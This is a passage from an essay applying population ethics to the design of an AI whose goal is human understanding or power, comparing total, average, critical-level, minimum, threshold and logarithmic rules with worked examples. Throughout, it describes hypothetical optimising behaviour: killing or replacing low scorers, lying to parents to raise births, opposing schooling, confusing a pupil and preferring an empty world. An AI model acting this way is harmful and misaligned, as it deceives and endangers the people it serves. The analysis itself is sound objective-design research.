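The total rule ranks teaching Ana and adding the newcomers equally, so the AI would do whichever took fewer resources. At present that would be teaching, since raising forty children is expensive. But Ana will eventually run out of things to learn. However well the AI teaches Ana, Ben and Chi, their total can't exceed 300, while adding newcomers can raise the total without limit. A population of 301 people who each score 1 ranks above the three of them with complete understanding of everything.

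### The epistemic repugnant conclusion

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the corresponding problem about welfare famous and named it the repugnant conclusion. In Arrhenius and Stefánsson's short version, for any population whose members all have very high welfare, there is a better population whose members all have very low positive welfare, if nothing else differs.

The epistemic repugnant conclusion is the same claim about understanding. For any group of n people who all have a very high score h, there is a larger group of n + m people that does better, even though each of them has only a very low positive score l. The total rule implies this because (n + m)l is larger than nh whenever m is larger than n(h − l)/l. If eight billion people all scored 100, a group of just over 800 billion people who all scored 1 would rank higher.

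Parfit was only partly worried about how good each life would be for the person living it. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, quote him as also worrying that the best kinds of experience and activity would vanish from the world. The same worry applies to understanding. Somebody who scores 1 might know that illness can pass from one person to another, but none of the 800 billion people could explain how a vaccine works. Most people who want humanity to understand the world would surely regard that as a disaster.

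### Where to put zero

A newcomer who scores 1 adds to the total only because the example has so far put the zero level at the bottom of the scale. If the designers put it at c instead, each person contributes u − c, and the total becomes

(u₁ − c) + … + (uₙ − c) = (u₁ + … + uₙ) − nc.

The choice of c matters only when the number of people can change, because each extra person lowers the total by c points before counting anything they learn. With c at 20, the forty newcomers would lower the total by 760.

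Population ethicists call c a critical level. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, distinguishes it from the neutral level, at which a life is neither better nor worse for the person leading it than a life with no experiences. The nearest equivalent for understanding is probably a mind with no beliefs. A designer can think that somebody who scores 5 is better off for understanding a little, and still set c at 20 so that the AI has no reason to create such people.

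Critical levels also have a practical advantage over averages, because an AI with a critical level would not need to know how much the ancient Egyptians understood to decide whether a birth was an improvement. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derived rules of this kind using an axiom they call independence of the utilities of the dead.

The disadvantage is that everyone below c now counts as a loss. The total rule seemed to protect Chi, but that protection depended on a low zero level.

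| Zero level | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total | Total without Chi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | −10 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 | 10 | −10 | −40 | −40 | 0 |

With c at 20, the AI gains 10 points if Chi dies. With c at 50, it would also gain from Ben's death, and if it couldn't teach anyone, it would rank an empty world above one with all three people. Newborns start below c whenever c is positive, but an AI that looked ahead would tolerate them if it expected them to rise well above c.

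High zero levels also produce strange choices about whom to create. The blog post *In Defense of Repugnance* points out that under a critical level, any world of horribly tormented people is better than some much larger world of people whose lives are slightly worth living. The same happens with understanding. Suppose c is 20, and the AI must create either a hundred deluded people at −50 or 7,001 people at 19. The deluded people would lower the total by 7,000 and the others by 7,001, so the AI would create the deluded people.

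### How many people the AI would want

Blackorby and colleagues discuss a simple population-planning example, and one can set up something similar for understanding. Suppose the AI has R units of resources and can choose the number of people, N. A person who receives x units reaches an understanding of √x, so each further unit helps less than the one before, and contributes √x − c to the total. Everyone learns equally well, so for any given N the AI does best to give everyone the same share, R/N. The total is then

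N(√(R/N) − c) = √(RN) − cN.

One more person contributes √(R/N) − c. But that person's share has to come from the others, who between them lose about half of √(R/N). Adding people therefore raises the total until

½√(R/N) = c,  which gives  N = R/(4c²).

With R at 10,000, the AI would choose a population of 2,500 if c is 1 and 625 if c is 2. If c is 0, the total is 100√N, which grows with N, so the AI always has an incentive to create more people.

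| People | Understanding of each | Total, c = 0 | Total, c = 1 | Total, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |
| 625 | 4 | 2,500 | 1,875 | **1,250** |
| 2,500 | 2 | 5,000 | **2,500** | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |

An AI following the average rule would choose a population of one and give that pupil all 10,000 units, because the average, √(R/N) − c, falls with every person added.

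Halving c quadruples the population the AI wants, which is worrying because nobody knows how to choose c. The AI also has no incentive to raise people's understanding far above the zero level. At the best N, everyone's understanding is exactly 2c, however large R is, so doubling the AI's resources doubles the population without increasing anyone's understanding.

The result for c = 0 is less alarming once we include the resources people need to survive, which the calculation leaves out. Suppose each person needs s units for food and shelter before they can learn anything. The total is then N√(R/N − s), or √(RN − sN²), which is largest when N = R/(2s). If s = 1, the AI would choose 5,000 people, each with an understanding of 1. So survival needs can limit the population even when the zero level doesn't, but the limit rises as s falls.

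### A defence of the total rule

One defence of the total rule is to accept the epistemic repugnant conclusion and argue that anyone who rejects it must accept a worse conclusion about groups of equal size. The argument starts with two groups of 1,010 people.

| | Group S | Group T |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 people | 91 each | 11 each |
| Other 1,000 people | 10 each | 11 each |
| Total | 10,910 | 11,110 |
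| Average | 10.8 | 11 |

Going from S to T costs ten people 80 points each and gives a thousand people 1 point each. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the epistemic repugnant conclusion is false, because ten people who score 80 are worth more than any number of people who score 1.
2. Then ten people's loss of 80 points outweighs a thousand people's gain of 1 point.
3. So S is better than T.
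4. But T has the higher total and the higher average, and no acceptable rule ranks S above T.
5. So we should accept the epistemic repugnant conclusion.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In general, S has n people at a high score a and n + m people at a low score z, while everyone in T has a score y just above z. The loss per person is h = a − y, and the gain per person is l = y − z.

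The claim that no acceptable rule ranks S above T rests on a survey of rules that do rank S higher. One could refuse to compare the groups, but groups of the same size should be easy to compare. Scoring a group by its best-informed member ignores the other 1,009 people. Scoring it by the gap between its best-informed and worst-informed members ranks every unequal group above every equal one, which is absurd. Rules that give people less weight the further down the ranking they come violate No Simpson.

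This survey leaves out at least one rule, though it is no great improvement on the others. An AI could first compare how many people reach 90, and look at the totals only to break ties. Under this rule, S is better however many people gain a point in T, and No Simpson is not violated. But the rule has a terrible implication, because taking one person from 89 to 90 would justify letting everybody below 89 forget everything they know. Parfit considered a related view about lives, on which losing one of the best things in life makes a change bad even if it brings people a great net benefit. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, he thought this view faced many objections, including elitism, and even called it "crazy".

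### Losing 80 points and never existing

The argument is weakest where it moves from the value of people who exist at 80 to the badness of losing 80 points. One can reject this step by adopting the average rule, which ranks T above S but also ranks ten people at 80 above any number of people at 1, and so avoids the epistemic repugnant conclusion. Some rules that mix the total and the average also give both results. The total rule treats the loss and the non-existence as equivalent, but it is the rule the argument is supposed to support. Its defenders have separate objections to the average rule, such as mere addition, and those seem to me to make up most of their case.

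There are also reasons to doubt the equivalence that don't involve averages. Suppose a drug protects ten people's memories, and without it their understanding scores would fall from 91 to 11. If the AI stops supplying the drug, those ten people are worse off, whereas nobody is worse off if ten people who would have scored 80 are never born. In his last work, Parfit still held that existing can be good for a person, so failing to create somebody withholds a benefit. But as Beard and Kaczmarek explain, his principles don't imply that the benefit of existing is worth as much as an equal benefit to somebody who exists anyway. He concluded that one outcome can be better than another in two ways, by benefiting people more in total or by benefiting each person more.

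An AI would need an exchange rate between the two. Beard and Kaczmarek give the example of n people at level 100 and 2n people at level 75, and say that Parfit offered no argument for how to make the trade. Suppose the designers counted gains to existing people double. Ten hours with Ana would then be worth 80 points, and the AI would need eighty newcomers at 1 point each to match that, instead of forty. Teaching would become more attractive, but creating enough new people would still score higher.

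### How good a barely positive score could be

Defenders of the total rule also argue that the epistemic repugnant conclusion isn't repugnant, because a barely positive score can be a good one. A naive scoring method puts people above zero as soon as they have one more true belief than false ones. Someone who answered a thousand yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would score above zero about half the time. Designers could instead set zero at the level of somebody who understands a good deal about the world, and a vast population just above that level might well be better than a small one of brilliant experts.

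Some philosophers make the same reply about welfare, claiming that a life barely worth living is quite good by present standards. Cowie (2016) argues that neither they nor their opponents are entitled to such claims, because we don't have a clear enough idea of what a minimally good life is like. An AI's designers are in a slightly better position, since they can stipulate what zero means instead of discovering it.

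But setting a high zero is the same as choosing a high critical level, and it has the same drawbacks. If zero is at 50 on the original scale, Dee's arrival lowers the total by 20 points. The total rule still never counts adding a person with a positive score as a loss, but only because Dee's score is now negative. And the higher the designers set zero to ensure that the crowd has a respectable level of understanding, the more living people have negative scores, and the AI could raise the total by removing them.

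### Paying for a crowd with deluded people

The total rule has an even less welcome implication, the very repugnant conclusion. In its epistemic form, a group of some people with very negative scores and a great many with barely positive ones can rank above a group whose members all score very high. For example, a million people at 1 and ten thousand at −99 have a total of 10,000, while ninety-nine people who understand everything, at 100 each, have a total of 9,900.

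Defenders reply that this is much easier to accept for understanding than for welfare. A person with a negative score is misinformed, perhaps badly, but needn't be in pain. They compare the situation to a free press, which leaves most people reasonably well informed and lets a few fall for conspiracy theories. We regret those few cases but don't conclude that a free press is bad for public knowledge.

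The reply is right that being misinformed is usually better than being tortured. But in the free press example the population stays the same size, so no new people make up for those who end up deluded. A free press also misleads people as a side effect, while an optimiser could do so on purpose. Suppose a couple would have a third child if they believed that children cost less than they do. The lie lowers each parent's score by 5 points, and the child will score 40 as an adult. If the zero level is 0, lying to the couple raises total understanding by 30 points.

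### What 29 philosophers and economists agreed on

Parfit spent decades looking for a theory that would avoid the repugnant conclusion and several other problems, and much of population ethics followed him. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 coauthors (2021) argue that the conclusion now gets too much attention. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, that the conclusion gives us no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They don't endorse the conclusion, the total view or any population policy.

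The authors disagree about why avoiding the conclusion isn't a requirement. Some think our intuitions about it are unreliable, because we can't grasp very large numbers, are bad at adding up many small amounts, or imagine ourselves among the people with excellent lives. Parfit (2016) had already replied to the point about large numbers. He argued that even if we can't picture a trillion people, we understand the belief that no number of barely worthwhile lives would be better than many very good ones. The point about large numbers is even weaker when understanding is measured from 0 to 100, because the numbers don't have to be large. Most people can imagine 301 pupils who have learned almost nothing, and would not rank them above three who understand everything.

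Others who wrote the statement note that the repugnant conclusion assumes populations can grow without bound, so a theory that implies it may never recommend anything repugnant in practice. *Population Ethics*, an introduction for students of utilitarianism, likewise says that the total view does not necessarily require us to maximise population size. In the resource calculation, for example, every person beyond the 2,500th lowers the total when c is 1. But what is possible in practice depends on who is acting. A government that accepted the total view could do little more than adjust family policy, while a very capable AI could look for ways to create and support people with fewer resources.

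The statement also doesn't justify using the total rule in an AI. A philosopher can accept that the larger population is better and still hold that nobody may deceive parents to bring it about, but an AI whose only terminal goal was total understanding would have no such objection to the deception.

### Whom the AI would create

The resource calculation assumed that people learn equally well and cost the same. Without that assumption, the AI would compare the points a person contributes above the zero level with everything that person costs. If somebody who receives x units reaches an understanding of f(x), each unit spent on such people adds

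(f(x) − c)/x

to the total. As long as it could create as many people as it could pay for, the AI would look for the kind of person and the amount of schooling that make this ratio largest, and spend everything it had at that rate.

Suppose it takes 1,000 units of resources to raise an expert who scores 80, and 50 units to raise someone with a basic education who scores 15. With c at 10, the expert contributes 0.07 points per unit and the person with a basic education contributes 0.1, so the AI would create twenty people with a basic education instead of each expert. With c at 14, they contribute 0.066 and 0.02, so the AI would create only experts. The total rule therefore doesn't always favour creating many people with little education. It may favour educating each person well if the first years of schooling achieve little on their own and the later years build on them.

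In a world of human parents, the AI would have reason to encourage births wherever children are cheap to raise and quick to teach. It might even oppose schooling. Suppose two more years of school would add 10 points to a young woman's score but lead her to have one fewer child, who would have scored 40. Under the total rule with c at 0, the extra schooling would lower the total by 30 points, and this calculation doesn't include her own wishes about school and children.

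### If digital people count

Human reproduction is slow, and most of the resources it requires go to keeping a child alive for years. An AI that could run people as software, and that included them in its total, would face neither limit. With the zero level at 0, cutting the upkeep s from 1 to 0.01 would raise the number of people that maximizes total understanding from 5,000 to 500,000. Each person's understanding would fall from 1 to 0.1, while the total would rise from 5,000 to 50,000.

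The forum post *Thoughts on the Repugnant Conclusion* describes the choice as how big to make each agent's "soul", and suggests that the outcome depends on the size of the "minimal-viable soul". If small souls are viable, the best universe may be full of ecstatic shrimp. An AI that values understanding would look for the smallest mind that can understand something and still count as a person.

Copying could lead to the opposite result. Once the AI had taught a digital Ana everything, a copy of her would start at 100 without a single lesson. If every digital person took the same resources to run, whatever they knew, the AI would fill its computers with copies of Ana instead of creating a crowd of people who barely understand anything. But under the total rule, the billionth copy adds as much as the first, which is hard to believe.

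Living humans would fare badly in either case. A goal of human understanding no longer protects people from replacement by robots once the robots count as people. If the food, land and energy that support one person could run a thousand digital people, each with the same score, replacing that person would raise the AI's total by 999 times that person's score.

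## Rules that give weight to the least-informed

Under the total rule, it makes no difference how little Chi understands to begin with, and many people would want that to matter. The obvious response is to use a distribution-sensitive rule, whose result depends on how understanding is spread and not only on its sum and the number of people. But some such rules do nothing for the people who understand least, and those that help them differ in how much help counts as enough.

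### Ten hours under each rule

The simplest way to favour Chi is to count only the lowest score, as the minimum rule does. Chi then gets all 10 hours and goes from 10 to 20. Chi would need 30 hours to catch up with Ben. The AI would then have to raise them together, giving Chi two hours for every one it gave Ben. Ana wouldn't get a lesson for the first 60 hours.

The median is the score of the person in the middle. Here that is Ben, who gets all 10 hours and reaches 60, the same score as Ana. People often prefer the median to the average because a few experts can't raise it, but it also ignores how little the people at the bottom understand. If Chi forgot everything, the median wouldn't change. To raise it in a large population, the AI would only need to bring half the people up to a good level, and it would choose whichever half took the least time to teach.

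A threshold rule counts the people, or the share of people, whose score reaches a fixed level. With the threshold at 50, Ana has already passed, Ben needs 5 hours and Chi needs 40. The AI gives Ben 5 hours and can't raise its own score with the other 5. If it had a minor second goal, such as saving electricity, it would stop teaching after Ben's 5 hours. Its score also wouldn't fall if Ana forgot 10 points' worth of what she knows.

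Who benefits depends on where the designers put the threshold.

| Threshold | Hours Ana needs | Hours Ben needs | Hours Chi needs | Who gets lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Chi |
| 50 | 0 | 5 | 40 | Ben |
| 70 | 2.5 | 15 | 60 | Ana |

Priority weighting adds up a concave function of the scores, one that rises more and more slowly, so a gain counts for more when the person understands less. A common choice is the logarithm, under which equal percentage gains count equally. An hour of teaching raises Chi's score by 10 percent, Ana's by 6.7 percent and Ben's by 5 percent, so the AI starts with Chi. After 5 hours Chi's score is 15, and another hour would raise it by 6.7 percent, the same as Ana's, so the AI divides its remaining time equally between the two. Chi gets a total of 7.5 hours and Ana gets 2.5. Ben, whose score is in the middle, gets none because Chi starts much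 lower and Ana learns twice as fast as Ben.

The effect of priority weighting depends on the function chosen. Summing the square roots of the scores is also priority weighting, but it gives Ana all 10 hours, just as the total rule does. Summing −1/u for each score u gives all 10 hours to Chi.

| Rule | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Chi's hours | Final scores (Ana, Ben, Chi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100, 40, 10 |
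| Sum of square roots | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100, 40, 10 |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 70, 40, 17.5 |
| Sum of −1/u | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60, 40, 20 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60, 40, 20 |
| Median | 0 | 10 | 0 | 60, 60, 10 |
| Threshold at 50 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 60, 50, 10 |

### What a point for Chi is worth

Economists use the Pigou–Dalton condition to test whether a rule favours an even spread. Under this condition, an outcome gets better if some amount moves from a person who has more to a person who has less, as long as the giver doesn't end up below the receiver. The condition can compare outcomes even though people can't hand over understanding like money. Scores of 55, 40 and 15 rank above the original 60, 40 and 10, since the only difference is that 5 points have moved from Ana to Chi.

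A sum of logarithms, or of any other strictly concave function, meets the condition. The total rule ranks the two outcomes equally. The minimum rule ranks the more even one higher here, but would rank them equally if the 5 points had gone from Ana to Ben. The median and threshold rules can both rank the more even outcome lower. If 5 points move from Ben to Chi, the median falls from 40 to 35. If Ben has just reached a threshold of 50, the same move reduces the number of people who pass from two to one.

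The Pigou–Dalton condition is weaker than it looks, because it covers only transfers in which one person gains as many points as the other loses. Moving an hour of lessons from Ana to Chi takes 4 points from Ana and gives Chi 1, so the condition doesn't settle whether the move is an improvement. Square roots and logarithms both satisfy the condition but can still give the lessons to different people. With Ana at 60 and Chi at 10, a point for Chi is worth about 2.4 of Ana's points under square roots, 6 under logarithms and 36 under −1/u. Under the minimum rule, no number of points for Ana makes up for the loss of one of Chi's.

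That last exchange rate is hard to defend if Chi barely gains. If Chi learned only a hundredth of a point per hour, the minimum rule would still give Chi all 10 hours, for a gain of a tenth of a point, when Ana could have gained 40. In a country of a million people, the AI could spend every hour it had on one person with severe brain damage and give the other 999,999 nothing. If that person couldn't learn at all, no lesson would raise the score, so the AI would have no reason to teach anyone.

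A refinement called leximin handles the case of the person who can't learn. It compares the lowest scores first, then the second-lowest if those are equal, and so on, so the AI would move on to the next person. But if the person at the bottom could gain even a hundredth of a point, all the hours would go back to them.

Logarithms do limit how much help slow learners get. In the example, Chi stops getting lessons once Chi's rate falls below about 0.44 points an hour, because the AI can then raise the total more by dividing its time between Ana and Ben. Someone who thinks slow learners have the strongest claim to help will find this limit too harsh. But some limit seems unavoidable, unless any gain for the least-informed, however small, justifies any loss to others.

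None of these rules gives the AI a reason to make Ana understand less for its own sake, but rules that penalise inequality directly can. One such rule takes the average score and subtracts the gap between the highest and lowest scores. At the start this gives 36.7 − 50, or −13.3. If Ana forgot 20 points' worth of what she knows, the average would fall to 30 and the gap to 30, so the result would rise to 0. Ana would lose and nobody would gain, which philosophers call levelling down. An AI using this rule would have a reason to confuse Ana, which may be much quicker than teaching Chi. Priority weighting avoids the problem because every loss lowers the sum, though a loss at the top lowers it less than one at the bottom.

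### Pass rates in Chicago

The No Child Left Behind Act applied a threshold rule to American schools, judging them largely by how many pupils reached a set level of proficiency. Florida's schools had already shown that staff may exclude weak pupils from a test, but a threshold also gives staff a reason to neglect some pupils who take it. Extra lessons improve a school's result most when they go to pupils just below the pass mark, and little when they go to pupils who will pass anyway or have no chance of passing.

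Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, looked for this pattern in the fifth-grade scores of Chicago's public schools. They studied the federal law introduced in 2002 and a similar city reform from 1996. At different starting levels, they compared pupils tested after each change with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Pupils in the middle made noticeable gains in reading and maths. The weakest pupils did no better than before, and the evidence about the strongest was mixed.

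This is what one would expect if teachers concentrated on pupils near the pass mark. Test scores can't show what teachers did in class, so Neal and Schanzenbach also draw on interviews in which Texas teachers described changing whom they helped. In slides on the study, Neal and Schanzenbach (2012) quote a press article in which somebody recalls staff being told to "cross off the kids who would never pass", along with those who would pass if they took the test the next day. Research elsewhere is mixed on which pupils gain under such systems, which isn't surprising, since a pass mark that is out of reach for most pupils in one district may be easy in another.

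Designers can keep an AI from neglecting people far below the pass mark by setting many thresholds and counting how many each person has passed. If there is a threshold at every whole number from 1 to 100, somebody who scores 60 has passed 60 of them, so the threshold rule becomes the total rule. If the thresholds double each time, at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the count closely follows the logarithm of the score, and most of the thresholds are low enough to give the AI a reason to teach people like Chi. Designers still have to decide how many thresholds to put near the bottom.

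### Is unequal understanding bad in itself?

Priority weighting and the minimum rule are easier to defend for welfare than for understanding. Many people think helping a miserable person matters more than helping a flourishing one. It is far less obvious that a group is worse off in its knowledge because some members understand much more than others. A few hundred people understand how to design a microprocessor, but hardly anyone would say that their knowledge makes everyone else's ignorance of the subject worse.

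The case for priority weighting has to rest on something like fairness, because the individual score should already reflect how much each person's understanding grows. The first things people learn may well be the most valuable, since learning to read opens up far more than learning a tenth language. But if learning to read is a larger gain in understanding, it should already earn more points, and taking logarithms of those points would count the same advantage twice.

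Kurtulmuş and Irzık argue in *Justice in the Distribution of Knowledge* that people have a fundamental interest in knowledge because they need it to work out what is good for them, what is good for everyone, and how to pursue both. They call the institutions that determine people's opportunities to acquire knowledge a society's epistemic basic structure. They consider it an injustice when a society organises these institutions in a way that systematically denies people the chance to learn what they need as individuals and citizens.

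For an AI, this suggests a threshold set at what a person needs to run their own life and take part in politics, rather than equal understanding of subjects like microprocessors. The idea also concerns opportunity. If Ben had good lessons available and chose to go fishing instead, he might understand little without having suffered an injustice. An AI that counted only understanding would have just as much reason to teach him as to teach someone who had never had a teacher.

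The distribution of knowledge can also be unfair because of how people use what they know. Imagine a civil court that hears 100 cases between rich people and poor people. Each side deserves to win 50, and the court decides 80 cases correctly, with 10 mistakes against each side. The rich then hire lawyers who prevent every mistake against them. The court now gets 90 cases right, but the rich win 60 and the poor only 40.

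A court can become more accurate and still leave the poor worse off, even counting only the cases they deserve to win. Suppose the lawyers also win one case that their rich clients ought to lose. The court is still right 89 times out of 100, which is better than before, but the poor now win 39 of the 50 cases they deserve to win instead of 40. Without that extra case, a critic could reply that the poor have lost only cases they should never have won, and that objecting to the change amounts to levelling down.

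Something similar could happen with understanding. If Ana is Chi's landlord and learns a great deal about contracts, Chi may end up with a worse lease without having forgotten anything. This seems a better reason to care about the gap than the idea that unequal knowledge is bad in itself. But the harm is to Chi's home and income, which an AI whose only terminal goal is understanding would not value for their own sake. A rule that favours low scores would be a crude remedy, because it would give the AI as much reason to close gaps in astronomy as gaps in tenancy law.

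As a compromise, designers could let fairness settle only ties, but the AI would still behave almost exactly as it would under the total rule. It would consider the spread of understanding only when two plans had the same total, which hardly ever happens when scores can take any value between 0 and 100.

Miller and Pinto's *Epistemic Equality* is about a different good: who gets to take part in producing knowledge and influence the result. In one of their examples, radiologists were asked to predict how fallout from Chernobyl would decay, and they dismissed what farmers knew about local soil and sheep grazing. An AI that followed the total rule would have its own reason to object, since ignoring the farmers left other people with a worse understanding. But it wouldn't need to believe that the farmers deserved a hearing, so it might ignore them whenever it expected them to have nothing to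 add.

Most of the work on who should have knowledge takes its framework from the philosopher John Rawls, according to *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*. Rawls held that social and economic inequalities must benefit the worst-off, which sounds like the minimum rule. But he meant this for a society's main institutions and for goods such as income, not for deciding how a tutor should divide its time. Favouring the worst-off also needn't mean teaching them directly. If Chi picked up enough of what Ana learned, the minimum rule would have the AI teach Ana. The alternative to Rawls named in the paper's title starts from people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do.

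### Removing Chi and adding Dee

The examples so far assume that the same three people exist whatever the AI does. If the AI can change who exists, the minimum rule favors removing Chi, the person it was supposed to help. Ten hours of lessons for Chi raise the minimum from 10 to 20. Removing Chi raises it to 40 immediately, and the AI could then spend its 10 hours on Ben and raise it to 60. The table gives each rule's result without any teaching for the original three people, for the group without Chi, and for the original three plus Dee, who scores 30.

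| Rule | Ana, Ben and Chi | Without Chi | With Dee added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Median | 40 | 50 | 35 |
| Number who reach 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share who reach 50 | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| Sum of logarithms, scores out of 100 | 14.6 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Sum of logarithms, scores out of 1 | −5.4 | −2.1 | −7.1 |

Newborns make the minimum rule even worse because they understand nothing yet. As long as people keep having babies, the minimum is 0, and teaching anyone else can't raise it. The AI could raise the minimum only by ending births and waiting for the youngest children to learn something. Leximin doesn't help, because it also compares the lowest scores first.

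A threshold rule can use either the share of people who pass or the number who do. Removing Chi raises the share, just as it raises an average. Removing Chi leaves the number unchanged, but a rule that uses the number still doesn't protect Chi. If Chi's food could support a newcomer who would reach 50, the AI would replace Chi with the newcomer. It would also have a reason to create as many people as it could at exactly 50, since any understanding beyond that wouldn't raise the count.

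The two rows for logarithms (to base 2) describe the same people with the same understanding. All that differs is whether the designers marked them out of 100 or out of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so anyone who scores more than one unit adds to the sum and anyone who scores less takes away from it. If the unit is c points, the sum becomes

Σ log(u/c) = Σ log u − n log c.

The last term works like a zero level, so the unit matters only when n can change. With a unit of 20 points, Ana and Ben count as gains and Chi as a loss. With a unit of 100, everyone who falls short of complete understanding counts as a loss. Designers could choose the unit just to get tidy numbers, without noticing that it determines whose existence counts as a loss.

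Logarithms also fail for people who understand nothing. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single newborn would outweigh everything the AI had ever taught. Adding 1 to each score before taking the logarithm avoids this and ensures that no person lowers the total. But it makes the epistemic repugnant conclusion easier to reach, because favouring the first points a person gains increases the reward for creating people who gain only those. Under the total rule, it took 301 people who each score 1 to outrank Ana, Ben and Chi with complete understanding. With log₂(1 + u), each of the three contributes 6.66 and each person who scores 1 contributes 1, so 20 such people are enough.

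### An objective for human power

The proposal Musk recalled, that an AI should maximise humanity's overall freedom of action, had no rule for combining different people's freedom. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) works out such a rule for a closely related goal, human power. Heitzig and Potham's intuition is that an AI with this goal would, among other things, teach people useful skills, so it might behave much like one that valued understanding.

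They measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain. Someone who can bring about any one of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so a free choice among eight outcomes is worth 3 bits. Goals that the person would reach only some of the time count for less. If I is one person's power in bits, the power of the whole population is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over everyone and ξ, a positive number, sets how strongly the rule favours people with little power.

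With ξ at 1, a person with a sure choice among k outcomes adds 1/k to the sum, so someone with two options adds 1/2 and someone with eight adds 1/8. Because of the minus sign, P is higher when the sum is smaller, so the AI raises P most by giving options to people who have few. Heitzig and Potham's earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), illustrates the trade-offs. If two people each have the same large number of options, one must gain two to make up for the other losing one. If the person who gains already has twice as many as the other, they must gain five. As ξ grows, the person with the least power dominates the sum, and the rule comes close to the minimum rule.

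Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms, one of which is the Pigou–Dalton condition. They also prove that it protects a person's last remaining choice to some extent. With ξ at 1, cutting one person from 1 bit to 0 lowers P, no matter how much power a second person who started with 1 bit gains. But gains for two others can outweigh the loss. If three people have 1 bit each, and one drops to 0 while the other two rise to 3, P rises from −0.58 to −0.32. A larger ξ protects more strongly. With ξ at 3, even unlimited gains for seven others would not outweigh the loss.

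A different axiom causes trouble when the number of people can change. Heitzig and Potham worry mainly about disempowerment, so they require that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged. They also require P to rise whenever anybody's power rises. Adding anyone less than all-powerful must therefore lower P, which in effect makes the zero level infinitely high.

They don't work through an example in which people come and go, but anyone can apply their formula to one. With ξ = 1, it gives the following results.

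| People in the sum | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with 3 bits each | 0.25 | 2 |
| Three people with 3 bits each | 0.375 | 1.4 |
| One person with 3 bits | 0.125 | 3 |
| Nobody | 0 | infinite |
| One person with 3 bits, and a dead person with 0 bits | 1.125 | −0.2 |

If a person who dies drops out of the sum, a birth lowers P from 2 to 1.4 and a death raises it from 2 to 3. Killing one of the two people would therefore raise P, whereas taking away all of that person's options would lower it to −0.2.

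Heitzig and Potham's AI weighs P over the whole future, with later dates counting for less. It picks better actions more often instead of always picking the best, partly in case the measure misses something important about power. Neither removes the incentive. The long-term score still rises whenever P is higher at later dates, and an action certain to leave nobody alive would have infinite value, so the AI would be certain to choose it over any action with a finite value.

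This reading may be uncharitable. The set of people in the formal model never changes, and nothing removes a person from the sum, so someone who died would presumably stay in it at 0 bits, the lowest power the model allows. P would then fall from 2 to about −0.2, and the AI would have a very strong reason to keep both people alive. The result depends on whether a dead person's term stays in the sum, which the formula doesn't specify. Births would count as a loss either way.

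The experiment in the 2025 version didn't test the rule for combining people, because it included only one human. In a small simulated world, a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the human's way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. That result is encouraging for the measure of individual power.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham wrote that issues with population ethics might arise in very large contexts, as they might with any approach to alignment. By 2026 they thought such issues likely, but they did not elaborate. The problem appears even with two people, since a robot that cares for an elderly couple can affect how long each of them lives. Heitzig and Potham may have had in mind systems that affect whole populations, because a household robot has little influence over who is born.

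## Compromises between total and average, and the impossibility theorems

The total rule gives the AI a reason to create people who understand almost nothing, and the average rule gives it a reason to remove people who understand less than average. A mixture of the two might avoid both faults, since neither rule has the other's. The philosopher Jeffrey Dunn took three such mixtures from population ethics and applied them to groups of believers. He wrote mostly about accuracy, but his arguments also apply to understanding.

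### Acting only when total and average agree

The simplest mixture is the two-dimensional rule. If T is a group's total and A its average, group X is better than group Y when

T(X) > T(Y) and A(X) > A(Y).

If total and average disagree, neither group is better. With a fixed number of people they always agree, so Ana still gets all 10 hours of teaching. The rule also doesn't support the worst actions that total or average alone would support. Removing Chi would raise the average but lower the total, and adding forty newcomers who score 1 would raise the total but lower the average.

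But the rule doesn't forbid these actions either. An AI has to do something, so its designers must tell it what to do when neither option is better. If it may take any step that doesn't make things worse, it can remove Ben and Chi, which leaves a total and an average of 60. Then it can add a newcomer who scores 5, for a total of 65 and an average of 32.5. Neither step counts as making things worse under the rule, yet the group ends up with a lower total and average than it started with. An AI that compared whole plans would avoid this particular problem.

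Planning ahead doesn't help with incentives that the two rules share. When there was room for only three people, replacing Chi with the quick learner Dev raised both the total and the average, so the two-dimensional rule recommends the swap outright.

Under this rule, whatever the size of the population, adding one person counts as a definite gain only if their score is positive and above the average. In a large population, though, most policies affect how many people are born. Suppose a schooling programme would raise a country's average from 50 to 60. If it also made the population more than a sixth smaller, the total would fall, and the AI could not use the rule to decide whether to run the programme.

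Dunn thinks the two-dimensional rule fails to rank groups too often. For example, it can't compare a group with a total of 100,000 and an average of 100 to one with a total of 1,000 and an average of 100.1. Most people would say the first group is doing better, because a tenth of a point on the average can't make up for a hundredfold difference in the total.

It also violates No Simpson, the principle that two groups which each do better than their rivals must do better together.

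| | Better group | Worse group |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 10 people at 100 | 10 people at 99 |
| Second pair | 11 people at 50 | 10 people at 49 |
| Combined total | 1,550 | 1,480 |
| Combined average | 73.8 | 74 |

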